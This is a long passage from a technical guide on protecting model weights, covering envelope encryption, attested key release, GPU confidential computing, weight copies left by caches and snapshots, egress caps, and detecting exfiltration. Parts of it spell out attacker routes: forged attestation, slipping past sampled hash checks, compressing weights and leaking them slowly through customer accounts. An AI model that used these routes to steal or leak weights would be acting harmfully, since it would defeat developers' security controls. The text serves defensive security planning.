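
Large cloud storage services encrypt files on their disks by default and manage the keys themselves. If a technician loses or steals a drive, nobody can read the data on it. A developer's own data centre gets the same protection if each storage server fetches its key from another machine at startup, because anyone who takes a drive that also holds the key can decrypt the data.

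This kind of encryption doesn't stop anyone with read permission, because the store decrypts files on request. That includes an intruder with a serving node's token and a storage administrator who can grant read permission. Of the six attacker positions described earlier, "encrypted at rest" in this sense fully protects against only the person who carries off a disk.

Some stores let the developer supply a key from its own key service. The developer then gets a log of when the store used the key and can cut off access by disabling the key. But the store still decrypts the files before sending them. To keep plaintext away from the store, the training job has to encrypt the weights before uploading them, as in the access table for the example model.

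### Envelope encryption

Envelope encryption uses two keys:

1. The training job generates a random data key, typically 32 bytes long, and encrypts the weights with it.
2. It sends the data key to a key service, which encrypts ("wraps") it with a second key and returns the result.
3. The training job deletes the plain data key, and the publisher stores the wrapped one beside the weights.
4. A serving node that needs the weights sends the wrapped key to the key service, which unwraps it if the node meets its policy.

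The second key never leaves the key service. Many services keep it in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that uses keys on request without revealing them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) points out that knowing a secret is then no longer enough for an attacker, who must satisfy a policy that the developer can change and log.

Replacing the second key is quick because the service only has to wrap the 32-byte data key again, while replacing the data key means encrypting 1 TB again. But replacing the second key helps only while the data key is still secret. Anyone who obtained the data key and kept the encrypted files can still read that version of the weights, even after both keys are replaced.

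Every cipher has a limit on how much data one key can safely encrypt, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that weights are more likely than most data to exceed it. AES-GCM, a common choice, can also encrypt only about 69 GB in one operation, so the example model's 10 GB files fit but a single 1 TB file wouldn't. Even smaller pieces are better, because a node has to receive a whole piece before it can check that nobody has changed it. Splitting the example model into 1 MB pieces requires a million 16-byte authentication tags, which add only 16 MB.

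Even when weights are encrypted, reading them should require permission and be logged. Pattern Labs and Anthropic accept that encrypted files can sit in a store with weaker security than the machines that decrypt them, but note that a thief might keep the files until someone breaks into the key service or finds a flaw in the cipher. A more immediate risk is that an intruder who has the files needs only the 32-byte key to complete the theft, and no limit on outgoing traffic will stop a transfer that small.

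### A cold start with attestation

If the key service checks only a node's credential, any program that steals the credential can get the data key. Remote attestation adds signed evidence from the hardware about which device and software are making the request. To keep the host's administrator from seeing the key, the node must also use it inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area of memory that the processor isolates from the rest of the machine, including its operating system.

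Pattern Labs, a security company now called Irregular, worked with Anthropic to design a system for running a secret model on a cloud provider's machines. A cold start in this kind of system has five steps, and each depends on an assumption that can fail.

1. **Measured boot.** As the protected environment starts, security hardware records hashes of the software that loads, called measurements. This assumes that the hardware records them correctly. A measurement identifies a program but doesn't show that the program is free of flaws.
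2. **Signed evidence.** The protected program creates a temporary pair of keys. The hardware signs a document that contains the measurements and the temporary public key. This assumes that nobody has stolen a signing key from the hardware or its maker, since a thief could use it to forge evidence.
3. **Policy check.** The key service verifies the signature and compares the measurements with a list of approved ones. This assumes that the list is up to date and that the service rejects environments running in debug mode, which an outsider can inspect.
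4. **Key release.** The service unwraps the data key, encrypts it with the temporary public key and sends it back. The host's own programs carry the message but can't read it. This assumes that the temporary private key never leaves protected memory.
5. **Decryption.** The node fetches the encrypted weights, decrypts them in protected memory, checks them against the signed manifest and passes them to the accelerators. This assumes that the loading program doesn't leak them.

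The third step can fail if the developer replaces a loading program because it has a security flaw but leaves the old program's measurements on the approved list. An attacker who controls a host can then start the old program, let it pass attestation and exploit the flaw. The developer should remove the old measurements as soon as the last server using that program has stopped.

Every update to the serving software changes its measurements, so the key service will refuse all updated nodes until someone approves the new values. For this reason, Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a small loading program that works with many models and seldom changes. They also recommend builds that anyone can reproduce exactly, so that the model's owner can check that the approved measurement belongs to the source code they read and not to a program that someone modified during the build.

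The key-release policy should require evidence from the accelerators as well as the processor, because a protected virtual machine can be genuine while one of its eight GPUs runs with its protections turned off.

### Where to run the key service

Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places for the key service:

| Location | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud provider's own key service | Easy to set up, and may already support attestation policies | The provider, or an intruder with the developer's administrator account, can get around the policy |
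| A machine the developer controls elsewhere | Neither of them can rewrite the policy from the cloud account | The developer has to build the attestation checks correctly and secure a connection over an outside network |
| Inside the TEE that runs the model | The key never leaves protected memory | Some TEEs have no permanent storage, so the key service must never stop running |

The first option is reasonable for a developer mainly worried about criminals, especially if separate people administer the keys. It offers little protection against the cloud provider itself, so a developer who uses confidential computing because it doesn't trust the provider should avoid keeping the key with that provider. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND's SL4 and SL5 effectively require the third option.

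### If the key service fails during a scale-out

Suppose 30 of the example model's 50 nodes run overnight. At 09:00 the deployment system starts the other 20, but the key service is down. The 30 running nodes keep answering requests because they already have the weights in accelerator memory, while the 20 new ones wait for the key. If the morning's demand needs all 50, each running node faces 1.67 times its normal load, and any that crashes can't serve requests again until the key service recovers.

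A key service does very little work. Starting 20 nodes takes 20 requests, or 2,000 if each of the 100 files has its own data key. The developer can therefore afford a second key service in another location in case the first fails, though it will be another system to defend. Neither service should depend on the cluster it serves. If a key service runs on machines that need its keys to start, nobody can restart them after a complete shutdown.

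While a node waits for the key, it can also download the encrypted files, which takes 17 minutes at 1 GB/s. Once the key arrives, the node only has to decrypt and load them. A few spare servers, already running, would cover a short outage, but their accelerators would be idle the rest of the time.

Two other remedies are dangerous. One is to save the unwrapped data key on each node's disk, which lets anyone who copies the disk decrypt the weights. The other is to release keys without attestation when the checking software fails. The node should stay out of service instead, as it should after a failed hash check.

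For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline and connecting it only when a server needs to decrypt weights. Connecting it by hand might work for a model that runs on a few machines with planned restarts. With 50 nodes that may crash at any hour, the deployment system has to make the connection, so an intruder who controls that system can make it too.

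### What current accelerators protect

Confidential computing has to cover the accelerator as well as the processor, because the model runs on the accelerator. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes how NVIDIA does this for two generations of its chips. The serving software runs in a virtual machine that an Intel or AMD processor isolates from the host. The GPU checks that NVIDIA signed its firmware, then establishes a session key with the driver in the virtual machine. GPU programs can run only after attestation succeeds.

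Because the GPU can't read the virtual machine's protected memory directly, the driver encrypts the weights again and puts them in a shared area called a bounce buffer. The GPU then copies the weights from the buffer and decrypts them. Newer hardware can encrypt the link itself and skip the buffer, but only if the processor, the GPU and any switch between them support it.

| Where the weights are | Protection |
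|---|---|
| Host memory | The processor encrypts the protected virtual machine's memory |
| Link from host to GPU | AES-GCM encryption with a 256-bit key, which also reveals changes |
| Links between GPUs in one server | None in the eight-GPU mode for Hopper; encryption in the design for Blackwell, the newer generation |
| GPU memory | Access control only, because the weights are in plaintext there |

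Jain and colleagues attribute the last row to speed. A GPU reads the weights for every token it produces, and decrypting them each time would slow it down too much. The GPU instead blocks other software from reading the memory that holds the weights, but this doesn't stop someone who can read the memory chips directly.

The unencrypted link between GPUs matters for a model as large as the example. One terabyte doesn't fit on a single GPU, but eight Hopper-generation H200s hold 1,128 GB together. In normal serving, the GPUs mostly exchange intermediate results, but a loader that copies weights from one GPU to another would send those weights over the unencrypted link.

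Blackwell GPUs did not solve this immediately. Nertney and Mandakolathur's paper describes encrypted links between up to eight of them, but in release notes from the same month, NVIDIA (2025) listed only single-GPU modes for Blackwell. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* now advertises protection across 72 GPUs in its Vera Rubin NVL72 system. Support depends on the installed software as well as the chip, so a developer should check which mode that software supports.

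With confidential computing, the developer no longer has to trust the host's operating system, the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines) or the provider's ordinary administrators. The developer must still trust the processor, the GPU, the firmware of both, the driver and everything inside the protected virtual machine.

Outsiders can inspect only part of that list. Gu, Valdez and colleagues studied an H100 GPU paired with an AMD processor in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2026). Much of NVIDIA's software is closed, so they had to work out its design by intercepting messages between components and reading patents. They couldn't establish which of the GPU's internal processors handles attestation, because NVIDIA's descriptions differ. Data also travels between the AMD processor and the GPU by several routes, each with its own format and protections, which gives attackers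 more places to look for a flaw. The researchers reported their security findings to NVIDIA before publishing.

Gu and colleagues stress that an attacker who compromises the virtual machine also defeats the GPU's protection. This limits how much attestation helps against a compromised serving process, the most exposed position in the earlier table. Boot measurements don't change when someone exploits a flaw in a running program, and an intruder who does so is inside the TEE, where the weights are already decrypted. Confidential computing mainly defends against whoever runs the machine, so the developer still needs to harden the serving software and limit what it can send out.

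### What it costs

Estimates of the slowdown vary widely. In NVIDIA's own benchmarks, inference with confidential computing reached up to 98% of normal performance. Jain and colleagues quote a latency increase of roughly 10–20% from earlier work, without giving the test conditions, and say that the delay discourages use in services that need fast answers. The figures aren't directly comparable, because a server can take longer over each answer and still handle nearly as many requests.

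In a fleet of 50 nodes, a 2% loss of throughput would equal the output of one node, and a 20% loss would equal that of ten. The actual loss probably depends on the model, the length of requests and how many the server handles at once. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, say the field still needs thorough benchmarks across hardware and workloads. A developer would do better to measure the loss on its own model than to rely on either figure.

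Tests of a running server also don't measure loading time. Once the weights are in GPU memory, relatively little data crosses the encrypted link, but during a cold start all 1 TB must cross it. With a bounce buffer, the processor decrypts each stored byte and then encrypts it again for the GPU. If one processor core can encrypt 4 GB/s and the driver uses only one, the encryption takes 250 seconds, compared with 100 seconds to read the files at 10 GB/s. Three cores in parallel would keep up with the storage.

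### The physical attacks of 2025

In autumn 2025, academic researchers published three attacks on protected environments in server processors, named Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. Battering RAM exposed memory that Intel and AMD processors were supposed to protect. WireTap recovered an attestation key from an Intel machine. TEE.fail did the same on newer hardware and showed that the stolen keys could also undermine attestation for NVIDIA's GPUs. All three attacks required physical access to a server, but the equipment cost about $1,000 or less. An amateur attacker, as RAND defines one, could afford that but would lack the necessary skill.

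Stealing an attestation key can do more damage than stealing one machine's secrets, because the thief can forge evidence that an unprotected computer is a genuine TEE. The key service will then release the data key to that computer. The developer can reduce this risk by having the key service accept requests only from registered machines in the developer's own guarded buildings, and only over a private network. The thief would then also need access to that network.

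Intel and AMD replied that their products were not designed to stop physical attacks of this kind. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, NVIDIA aims to protect against "basic physical attacks", including devices that record traffic on the memory bus, but not against "sophisticated" ones. NVIDIA depends on the processor makers to protect host memory, so it can't promise stronger protection for that memory than they do. For now, data centers still need locks, cameras and escorts to guard against a cloud technician with time alone beside a server.

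### What the draft SL5 standard asks of future hardware

The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues doesn't make that exclusion. It would require tamper protection wherever confidential data exists in plaintext, including in the accelerator's computing cores and memory. A chip that detected tampering might erase its contents.

They also object to how much NVIDIA's design depends on the processor. On Blackwell, memory isolation and code verification both rely on the processor's TEE, so a flaw there weakens the GPU as well. Under the draft, an accelerator would store its own keys and control which memory the host can read. It would block the host's access before decrypting anything and encrypt all results before restoring that access. It would also run only code with an approved signature, down to the individual operations that make up a model.

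A compromised host might move weights out of protected memory through a sequence of signed operations that are each permitted. Thiergart and colleagues say that current products have no mechanism to prevent this. They consider two remedies promising. The first is firmware that accepts only approved sequences, as in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that doesn't trust the host processor at all. The second is to merge many operations into a few large programs and verify that those can't leak data. Developers could do this without waiting for a chip maker, but it would complicate their software. New hardware features take years to develop, and the draft leaves open whether suitable accelerators will exist in time.

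Gekker and colleagues propose a more radical device, a secure weight module, which would store the weights and run all inference inside one tamper-resistant enclosure, with no operating system or driver. Its only interface would accept prompts and return answers. The weights would sit in write-once memory, and fixed circuits would keep them from reaching the area that holds inputs and outputs. The module would therefore prevent changes to the weights, as a read-only mount does, but in hardware instead of software, and it would also prevent copying.

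Their agenda draws on interviews with more than 20 experts, who ranked confidential computing fourth and the module eighth in importance among AI security priorities. Three of the authors work for Irregular, and the paper discloses that some of its recommendations could bring the company business, although the ones it names involve services such as testing and auditing.

Leading firms estimate that tamper resistance against the most capable states will take 18 months to four years to develop, and Gekker and colleagues expect a complete module to take several years. They suggest keeping the loss of performance below 10%. Customers could still train an imitation of the model on the module's answers, and Gekker and colleagues consider limiting that leakage an unsolved problem. The module would also suit serving better than research, because it would return only answers and researchers could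 not see what happens inside the model.

An alternative is to protect the whole building instead of a single device. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes SL5 facilities built only to run trained models. They would be divided into separate zones and use data diodes, which are network links whose hardware can carry data in only one direction.

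## Copies left on disk and in memory after a cold start

A key service decides which nodes may decrypt the weights, but it can't control what a node keeps afterwards. Operators also keep extra copies because a server starts fastest when the weights are already nearby. Most ways of doing this put the weights where the store's permissions and logs don't apply.

### Disk caches and host memory

A local disk cache avoids the network transfer. *ServerlessLLM* (2024) describes a system that loads weights through several levels of storage on each GPU server. If each node in the example fleet reads its own disk at 10 GB/s, all 50 nodes can load the weights in 100 seconds instead of 83 minutes.

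The store's read-only setting doesn't cover the cache. The store's log records the first download but not later reads from the cache, and the node's file permissions control who can open the cached files.

Keeping weights in host memory is faster still. Zhu and colleagues cut the loading time for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a model with 284 billion weights, from 20.1 seconds to 0.4 seconds. The 0.4 seconds excludes the slow disk read, which a background program does while the serving software starts.

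The system also converts the weights in advance to the layout the GPUs need. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the converted copy takes up 868 GB, compared with 805 GB for the published files. The converted copy is as useful to a thief as the original, but its hashes don't match the signed manifest, so a search for the manifest's hashes won't find it. The publisher should convert the weights and sign the result.

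### Snapshots of a running server

A snapshot saves a server's memory so that a new server can resume from that point. According to Google Cloud's *About GKE Pod snapshots*, Google's Kubernetes service copies GPU memory, including the weights, into host memory, then writes the snapshot to a storage bucket. The snapshot leaves out mounted weight volumes, but a thief could still get the weights from the saved memory. For pods with several GPUs, the service supports snapshots only on the small L4 type, so the example model couldn't use them.

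In the default setup from Google Cloud's *Prepare for Pod snapshots*, the serving pods' accounts can read and write the snapshot bucket. An intruder who can't alter the weights through a read-only mount may therefore be able to alter the snapshot from which other servers start. The snapshot also contains the running program, so an altered one could carry malicious code. A restored server resumes after the point where it checked the manifest, so it doesn't repeat that check. The operator should sign each snapshot, verify the signature before restoring, and remove write access from ordinary servers if the product allows it.

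Snapshots can expose keys too. Kubernetes' *Kubelet Checkpoint API* warns that a checkpoint, its form of snapshot, typically writes all of a container's memory, possibly including encryption keys, to the node's disk. Only the node's administrator should be able to read the file there, but if someone moves it to another machine, the file's owner on that machine can read everything in it. A server should erase the weights' data key from memory before anyone takes a snapshot.

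For large models, a snapshot that includes the weights may not even save time. Saereesitthipitak, Feigin and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Recovery for LLM Serving via Decoupled Device Memory Lifetime in Dynamo*, tested NVIDIA's serving software on eight B200 GPUs. The ordinary restarts had the weights already in host memory:

| Method | Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary restart | 106 s | 157 s |
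| Snapshot with weights | 41 s | 190 s |
| Snapshot without weights, which the node reloads from storage | 22 s | 50 s |
| Snapshot without weights, which are still in GPU memory | 17 s | 26 s |

Modal, a hosting company, warns that GPU snapshots may slow a cold start spent mostly on loading weights. Leaving the weights out of the snapshot is therefore better for both speed and confidentiality.

### Weights that outlast the server

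The last row of the table depends on a separate program, the GPU Memory Service, that keeps the weights in GPU memory when the server crashes. Servers have read-only access to these weights, and the GPU blocks any attempt to change them. Without this protection, an intruder in the serving process could alter the loaded copy even if the files on disk were mounted read-only.

A standby server can attach to the same weights and take over after a crash. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, this took 5.4 seconds. The standby needs 4–8 GiB of extra memory per GPU but no second copy of the weights. Crashes are common enough to justify keeping a standby. Saereesitthipitak and colleagues counted 5,762 restarts in 18 weeks on a cluster with about 150 model servers.

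Stopping the server no longer removes the weights from the GPU. Other programs on the node may be able to attach as readers, so the operator has to restrict access to the service. Once the last reader disconnects, the service can grant write access again, so a server that attaches later should check the weights before using them.

### Loading from another node

A new server can also copy weights from one that is already running. Doing this with NVIDIA's *ModelExpress* cut the total startup time for DeepSeek-V4-Pro from 8 minutes to 1 minute 44 seconds, partly because the new server also received compiled code. Zhu and colleagues copied the same model's weights to several nodes at once in 0.32 seconds, compared with 87 seconds for existing software.

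A change to the weights in one server's memory normally disappears when that server stops. This protection is weaker if new servers load their weights from that server, because they receive the altered weights and then pass them on to others, while the store's files remain intact and read-only.

Runway, which makes video generation models, checks such transfers by sampling. *60x Faster Cold Starts* (Farias and Sammons, 2026) describes hashing 100 randomly chosen values from each tensor and comparing the result with hashes from the first server that loaded the model from storage. This catches widespread corruption, but if someone changes 0.1% of the values in one tensor, the sample misses the change about 90% of the time. The sampled positions also come from a fixed seed, so an attacker who knows the seed could avoid changing those values.

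Hashing all the weights once they are in GPU memory is safer, but the result may not match the hashes of the published files. Runway's servers once crashed because the software had recorded hashes before converting the weights to a smaller number format. The publisher should therefore load each version on a trusted machine and sign hashes of the weights in their final form.

The store's log becomes less useful as well. Runway's system avoids 347 TB of transfers a day, so a storage log would not record them as reads. In NVIDIA's design, a coordinating service matches new servers with sources but never handles the weights, so it can log the match but not the bytes that moved. In *fabric-lib* (2025), 256 training GPUs write a model with a trillion weights directly into the memory of 128 inference GPUs in 1.3 seconds, and the receiving nodes do not detect the transfer. The design suits reinforcement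 learning, where the weights change constantly, but a customer-facing server shouldn't accept writes from a training cluster.

Access rights to the weight store don't control transfers between servers. Runway's servers exchange numbers through a shared database before a transfer, which confirms that both are running but not that the receiver is authorized. In Zhu and colleagues' system, a node needs only a 64-byte handle to read the weights of another node on the same GPU network. The operator needs a separate network for the fleet, and the source server should require the same proof of identity from a new node as the key service does.

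### Streaming straight to the accelerators

ModelExpress can also stream weights from an object store to the GPU through a small, reusable buffer in host memory, without saving them to disk. H Company, an AI developer, reports that this made reading weights from Amazon's object store three times faster. The shared file system that Red Hat describes can bypass host memory.

Streaming adds no lasting copy beyond the one in accelerator memory, and the store checks permissions and logs the access at every start. But all 50 nodes again compete for the store's bandwidth. If the data bypasses host memory, the CPU can't decrypt or hash it, so the GPU has to do both.

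According to the documentation for NVIDIA's *ModelExpress*, the serving pod itself uses the storage credentials, so an intruder in the pod may be able to steal them. ModelExpress chooses the loading method automatically and tries to load weights from another server before it tries storage. An operator who wants the store's log to record every load has to turn off transfers between servers.

### Counting the copies

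When all 50 nodes are running with local caches, there are 101 copies of the example model: one in the store, 50 on local disks and 50 in accelerator memory. The table includes a copy if its plaintext or its key still exists.

| State of the fleet | Ordinary disk caches | Caches with keys lost at shutdown | No disk caches |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 50 nodes running | 101 | 101 | 51 |
| 30 running, 20 shut down | 81 | 61 | 31 |
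| All shut down | 51 | 1 | 1 |

Each snapshot that includes the weights adds one copy to every figure. Host memory can hold another copy for each running node, which brings the maximum to 151 before counting snapshots.

The middle column assumes that each node generates its own random key and holds it only in memory. If the nodes instead cache the files as the publisher encrypted them, the key service still has the key after the nodes shut down, and anyone who later obtains it can read all 50 caches.

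Losing the key also makes the cache useless after the machine restarts, so a cache with a temporary key only speeds up restarts of the serving program. If 20 nodes shut down every night, they have to download 20 TB each morning, which takes 33 minutes at the store's 10 GB/s.

### Erasing copies when a node changes hands

AWS similarly encrypts each local disk on a rented machine with a key that exists only inside a hardware module, and destroys the key when the customer stops or terminates the machine. But AWS's *Data persistence for Amazon EC2 instance store volumes* notes that the data survives a reboot. Reassigning a Kubernetes node to another team often doesn't involve stopping or terminating it, so the next team may inherit the cache.

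Cryptographic erasure makes encrypted data unreadable by destroying its key. It works only if no backup of the key survives. In September 2025, NIST revised its advice on erasing storage, *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025). According to NIST (2025), the new edition expands the guidance on destroying keys and clarifies when keys managed outside the storage device may be acceptable.

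| Copy | Do the store's controls still apply? | How to erase it |
|---|---|---|
| Local disk cache | No. The node needs its own permissions, read log and integrity check | Destroy every copy of the disk's key, or use the disk's secure erase function |
| Host memory | No. The node's administrator can read it | Stop the programs, overwrite their buffers and power the machine off |
| Snapshot | Only if the operator sets up the same controls for the snapshot bucket | Delete the snapshot, its backups and any copies on nodes |
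| Accelerator memory, whether loaded from storage or another node | No. The GPU software decides who can read or write | Stop every program that holds the weights, overwrite the memory and reset the GPU |

According to Google Cloud's *Restore a workload from a Pod snapshot*, deleting a snapshot's Kubernetes record also removes its stored files. The storage bucket's soft-delete feature keeps deleted files recoverable for a time, and Google Cloud recommends turning it off to save money. Turning it off also makes erasure faster, but the operator then can't recover a snapshot deleted by mistake.

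On a rented machine, accelerator memory is the hardest place to verify that no copy of the weights remains. Jain and colleagues mention attacks that exploit incomplete clearing of hardware in public clouds, although their defence doesn't address them. A developer should overwrite the memory before returning the machine and get the provider's clearing procedure in writing.

### Obscuring the copy in accelerator memory

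In June 2026, Jain and colleagues proposed CloakLM, software that makes the plaintext weights in accelerator memory harder to interpret. They assume an observer who is on another tenant's machine, is on another tenant's GPU on the same network, or has physical access to the hardware. The observer can obtain raw bytes but doesn't have the serving software's record of where each tensor is.

CloakLM has three defenses. The first fills the connection between the host and the GPU with harmless traffic, which slows copying and hides real transfers. The second loads the model's layers in random order. The third scatters the weights across physical memory and can move them again later, while still presenting an orderly layout to the serving software.

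The researchers tested models with 8 to 30 billion weights and found no measurable slowdown in answering requests when they reshuffled memory only rarely. The extra traffic increased loading time by 9.1 seconds for the smallest model and 35.5 seconds for the largest. The paper gives this as about 1.1 seconds per gigabyte, but its measurements fit 1.1 seconds per billion weights. If those models used two bytes per weight and the delay keeps growing in proportion to file size, the example model would take about ten minutes longer to load.

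Without CloakLM, the researchers rebuilt models of up to 11 GB from raw memory in about eight hours, but with it they couldn't rebuild even a 64 MB model in that time. Copying 48 GB with CloakLM took over 8 minutes instead of 45 seconds. A simulated observer on the connection could rebuild a small image classifier exactly without the defence, but only a near-random one with it.

CloakLM defeated the methods the researchers tried, but an attacker who knows how it works might develop better ones. Eight minutes is also short compared with the weeks a server may run. Jain and colleagues describe their goal as "cost imposition, not secrecy". They exclude attackers who control the host or can read its memory maps, so CloakLM doesn't protect against a compromised serving process with that access.

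CloakLM also conflicts with some of the fastest loading methods. Zhu and colleagues load weights quickly by putting all of a GPU's weights in one continuous block that other nodes can read. CloakLM breaks up such blocks because they help an observer. A developer on shared hardware may therefore have to choose between CloakLM and faster loading.

### Choosing a faster start

For a developer mainly worried about theft, direct streaming is the best starting point. Keeping weights in GPU memory is a good addition for crash recovery because it doesn't create another copy. The times below come from different models and machines, so they show how much time each method can save but can't be used to rank the methods.

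| Method | Startup time gained | Copies added for 50 nodes | Control needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local disk cache | 83 minutes to 100 seconds for the example model | 50 | Temporary keys and a hash check at every start |
| Weights in host memory | 20.1 to 0.4 seconds of loading (Zhu and colleagues) | Up to 50 | Few node administrators, and a shutdown before reassignment |
| Weights kept in GPU memory, with a standby server | 157 to 5.4 seconds after a crash (Saereesitthipitak and colleagues) | None, but the weights outlast the server | Restricted access to the memory service, and a GPU reset before reassignment |
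| Snapshot with weights | 106 to 41 seconds for a small model; a loss for a large one | One per snapshot | The same protection as the weight store, plus a signature |
| Snapshot without weights | 157 to 26 seconds if the weights are still in GPU memory | None, but it may contain keys | A signature, and removal of keys beforehand |
| Transfer from another node | 8 minutes to 1 minute 44 seconds (NVIDIA) | None beyond each server's own | A separate network, proof of identity and full hashes |
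| Direct streaming | Reading from storage three times faster (H Company) | None beyond each server's own | Store access that ends after loading |

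## Limiting how fast weights can leave the network

Whichever loading method an operator chooses, an intruder who reads the weights on a serving node still has to get the copy out. An egress limit caps the data that may leave a machine or network in a given time. It doesn't protect integrity at all, but it can make theft slow, because weights are large and the answers a model sends are small. The shortest possible time for a theft over the network is:

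*time = size of the copy ÷ outbound rate available to the thief*

Sending the 1 TB example model out of the network takes 11.6 days at 1 MB/s and about 3.2 years at 10 kB/s. The cap has to apply to the whole network, because an intruder may control many nodes. If each of the 50 nodes may send 1 MB/s, an intruder who controls all of them can send a different 20 GB from each and steal the whole model in five and a half hours.

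A public service's cap on outgoing data must be high enough for its normal traffic. If the fleet produces one million tokens a second, and each token is about four bytes of text, it sends 4 MB/s in ordinary use, or 1 TB every 2.9 days. A lower cap would delay customers' answers, and busy hours would require a higher one. A cap that permits public serving may therefore not stop a thief who copies the weights out slowly.

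### How much to shorten the estimate

The thief may not need to copy out the full terabyte, because the weights can be compressed first. A company serving customers needs a model that runs efficiently, but a thief can accept a copy that takes a lot of work to restore. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that such compression could make the files 16 to 100 times smaller. Those figures assume the weights start at two bytes each. The example model uses one byte per weight, so the equivalent reduction is 8 to 50 times.

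The evidence is better for the lower compression factors. A model with 1.5 billion weights, compressed roughly 16-fold and then restored, scored 54.9% on a standard knowledge test, compared with 56.5% for the original. A model with 7 billion weights fell further, from 70.5% to 61.2%, when compressed to about a seventh of its size, although it received much less retraining. The largest factors come from a model with 70 billion weights. The researchers measured how closely its compressed weights matched the originals but didn't fully test whether the model still worked. They also found signs that larger models compress more easily, so the results for small models may not be the worst case for a frontier developer.

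Dividing the estimate by 8 is reasonable for planning, and dividing it by 50 can serve as a stress test. For research servers, RAND similarly advises assuming that a useful copy might be a tenth of the full size.

| Outbound rate | 1 TB | One-eighth | One-fiftieth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GB/s | 17 minutes | 2 minutes | 20 seconds |
| 4 MB/s (the public service above) | 2.9 days | 9 hours | 1.4 hours |
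| 1 MB/s | 11.6 days | 35 hours | 5.6 hours |
| 10 kB/s | 3.2 years | 4.8 months | 23 days |

### The share of traffic a thief can use

These times hold only if the thief can use everything the network sends. In a service that checks its outgoing traffic, data leaves only as answers to customers, so a thief would need accounts to receive it. For a service with 100 million daily users, Brown and colleagues guess that a thief could control up to 200,000 of the accounts without arousing suspicion and use at most a tenth of the data those accounts receive. The table applies their assumptions to the example model.

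| What each user receives per day | Data per user | 1 TB | One-eighth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | 30 kB | 4.6 years | 7 months |
| The same plus one image | 1.5 MB | 33 days | 4 days |
| The same plus 30 minutes of voice | 30 MB | 40 hours | 5 hours |
| The same plus 30 minutes of video | 1.2 GB | about 1 hour | 8 minutes |

The inputs are rough guesses, but the rows differ so much that the type of output clearly matters more than anything else in the table. An egress limit can protect a text service reasonably well but is almost useless for one that sends video from the same network. Brown and colleagues suggest putting the language model on separate servers from the systems that produce images and sound, so that the language model's servers need only enough outbound capacity for text. However, the weights of the image and video models would still be protected only by the higher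 limit.

Slowing a thief down also helps only if someone notices the theft or the model loses its value in the meantime. Brown and colleagues assume a 0.1% chance of detection per day. At that rate, a thief who needs 4.8 months would finish undetected 87% of the time, and one who needs 3.2 years would do so 31% of the time. With a 1% daily chance of detection, those figures fall to 23% and about 0.001%. The calculation keeps the daily chance constant, although a thief who sends more data is presumably easier to notice. Even so, a developer with a low cap and poor monitoring has much less protection than the transfer time suggests.

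### Defences that change the weights

Brown and colleagues also tested three ways of altering the weights themselves to make theft harder or easier to trace.

The first was extra training to make a model harder to compress. It raised the size of a usable copy by only about 3–10%, which would lengthen a 4.8-month transfer to 5.3 months at best.

The second was to rearrange the weights at intervals without changing the model's answers, so that pieces stolen at different times wouldn't fit together. The researchers found that an attacker who knew about the defence could undo it for a single layer with little effort, but that recovering a whole model this way was much harder. The defence may still hinder a thief, but a developer shouldn't rely on it.

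They preferred the third, a forensic watermark, which hides a short record in the weights of when and where a copy originated. Adding it to one layer took a tenth of a second, and the researchers could still read the full record after further training. They didn't test whether a thief could deliberately remove it. A developer could use the watermark to identify which copy leaked, but it doesn't prevent theft.

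Watermarks complicate the integrity checks described earlier because each watermarked copy has different hashes, so the publisher has to sign a separate manifest for each copy. If all 50 nodes load from one shared disk, they get the same watermark, which identifies the disk but not the node.

### The cap in the draft SL5 standard

The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues makes an egress limit the final barrier around a Weight Enclave. Hardware would enforce a fixed maximum on outbound data, so the limit would hold even if nobody noticed the theft and every other protection had failed. An intruder with administrator access to the serving nodes couldn't raise it.

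The draft states that this control assumes the protected models are much larger than the outputs that need to cross the boundary. Where they aren't, the draft requires other controls instead. The assumption is easier to meet in the draft's enclave than in a public service, because the enclave sits inside a larger network with no outside connections. The draft is mainly intended for developers whose models do research internally.

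Internal use can also produce a lot of text. If AI researchers inside the company generate a million tokens a second, the enclave has to send the same 4 MB/s as the public service. Thiergart and colleagues propose reducing this rate by processing results before they leave the enclave. For example, the enclave could remove the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. If that makes up 90% of the tokens, the rate falls to 0.4 MB/s, and a full copy of the example model takes 29 days instead of 2.9. The enclave could also send out only high-level plans for experiments, which less capable models outside would carry out. Systems that need large amounts of the model's output could also move inside the enclave.

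The cap also applies to the developer's own transfers. At 10 kB/s, sending a new 1 TB version to another site would take 3.2 years, so the developer would have to move large files on encrypted drives. The cap could also make it impractical to train one model across several sites.

The draft sets no number for the cap. Developers are to choose one based on the model's size and the expected attacker, and the thresholds are listed as an open question. A developer could start from the time it needs to discover and stop an intrusion. If that is 90 days, and a useful copy may be one-eighth of 1 TB, the total outbound rate has to stay below about 16 kB/s.

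### Recomputing answers to find deviations

If a service has to send more data than such a cap allows, it can instead make most of the traffic useless to a thief. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking whether answers came from the model. A language model usually chooses each token partly at random, but the choice depends on a starting number called a seed. With the same model, prompt and seed, a second computer should get almost the same answer.

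1. The server that handles customers' requests logs each prompt, answer and seed, along with the versions of the model and software.
2. A separate verification server picks some of the logged answers at random and runs the model on them again.
3. It scores how plausible each token is, given the seed. The security team investigates answers that differ too much from what the model should have produced.

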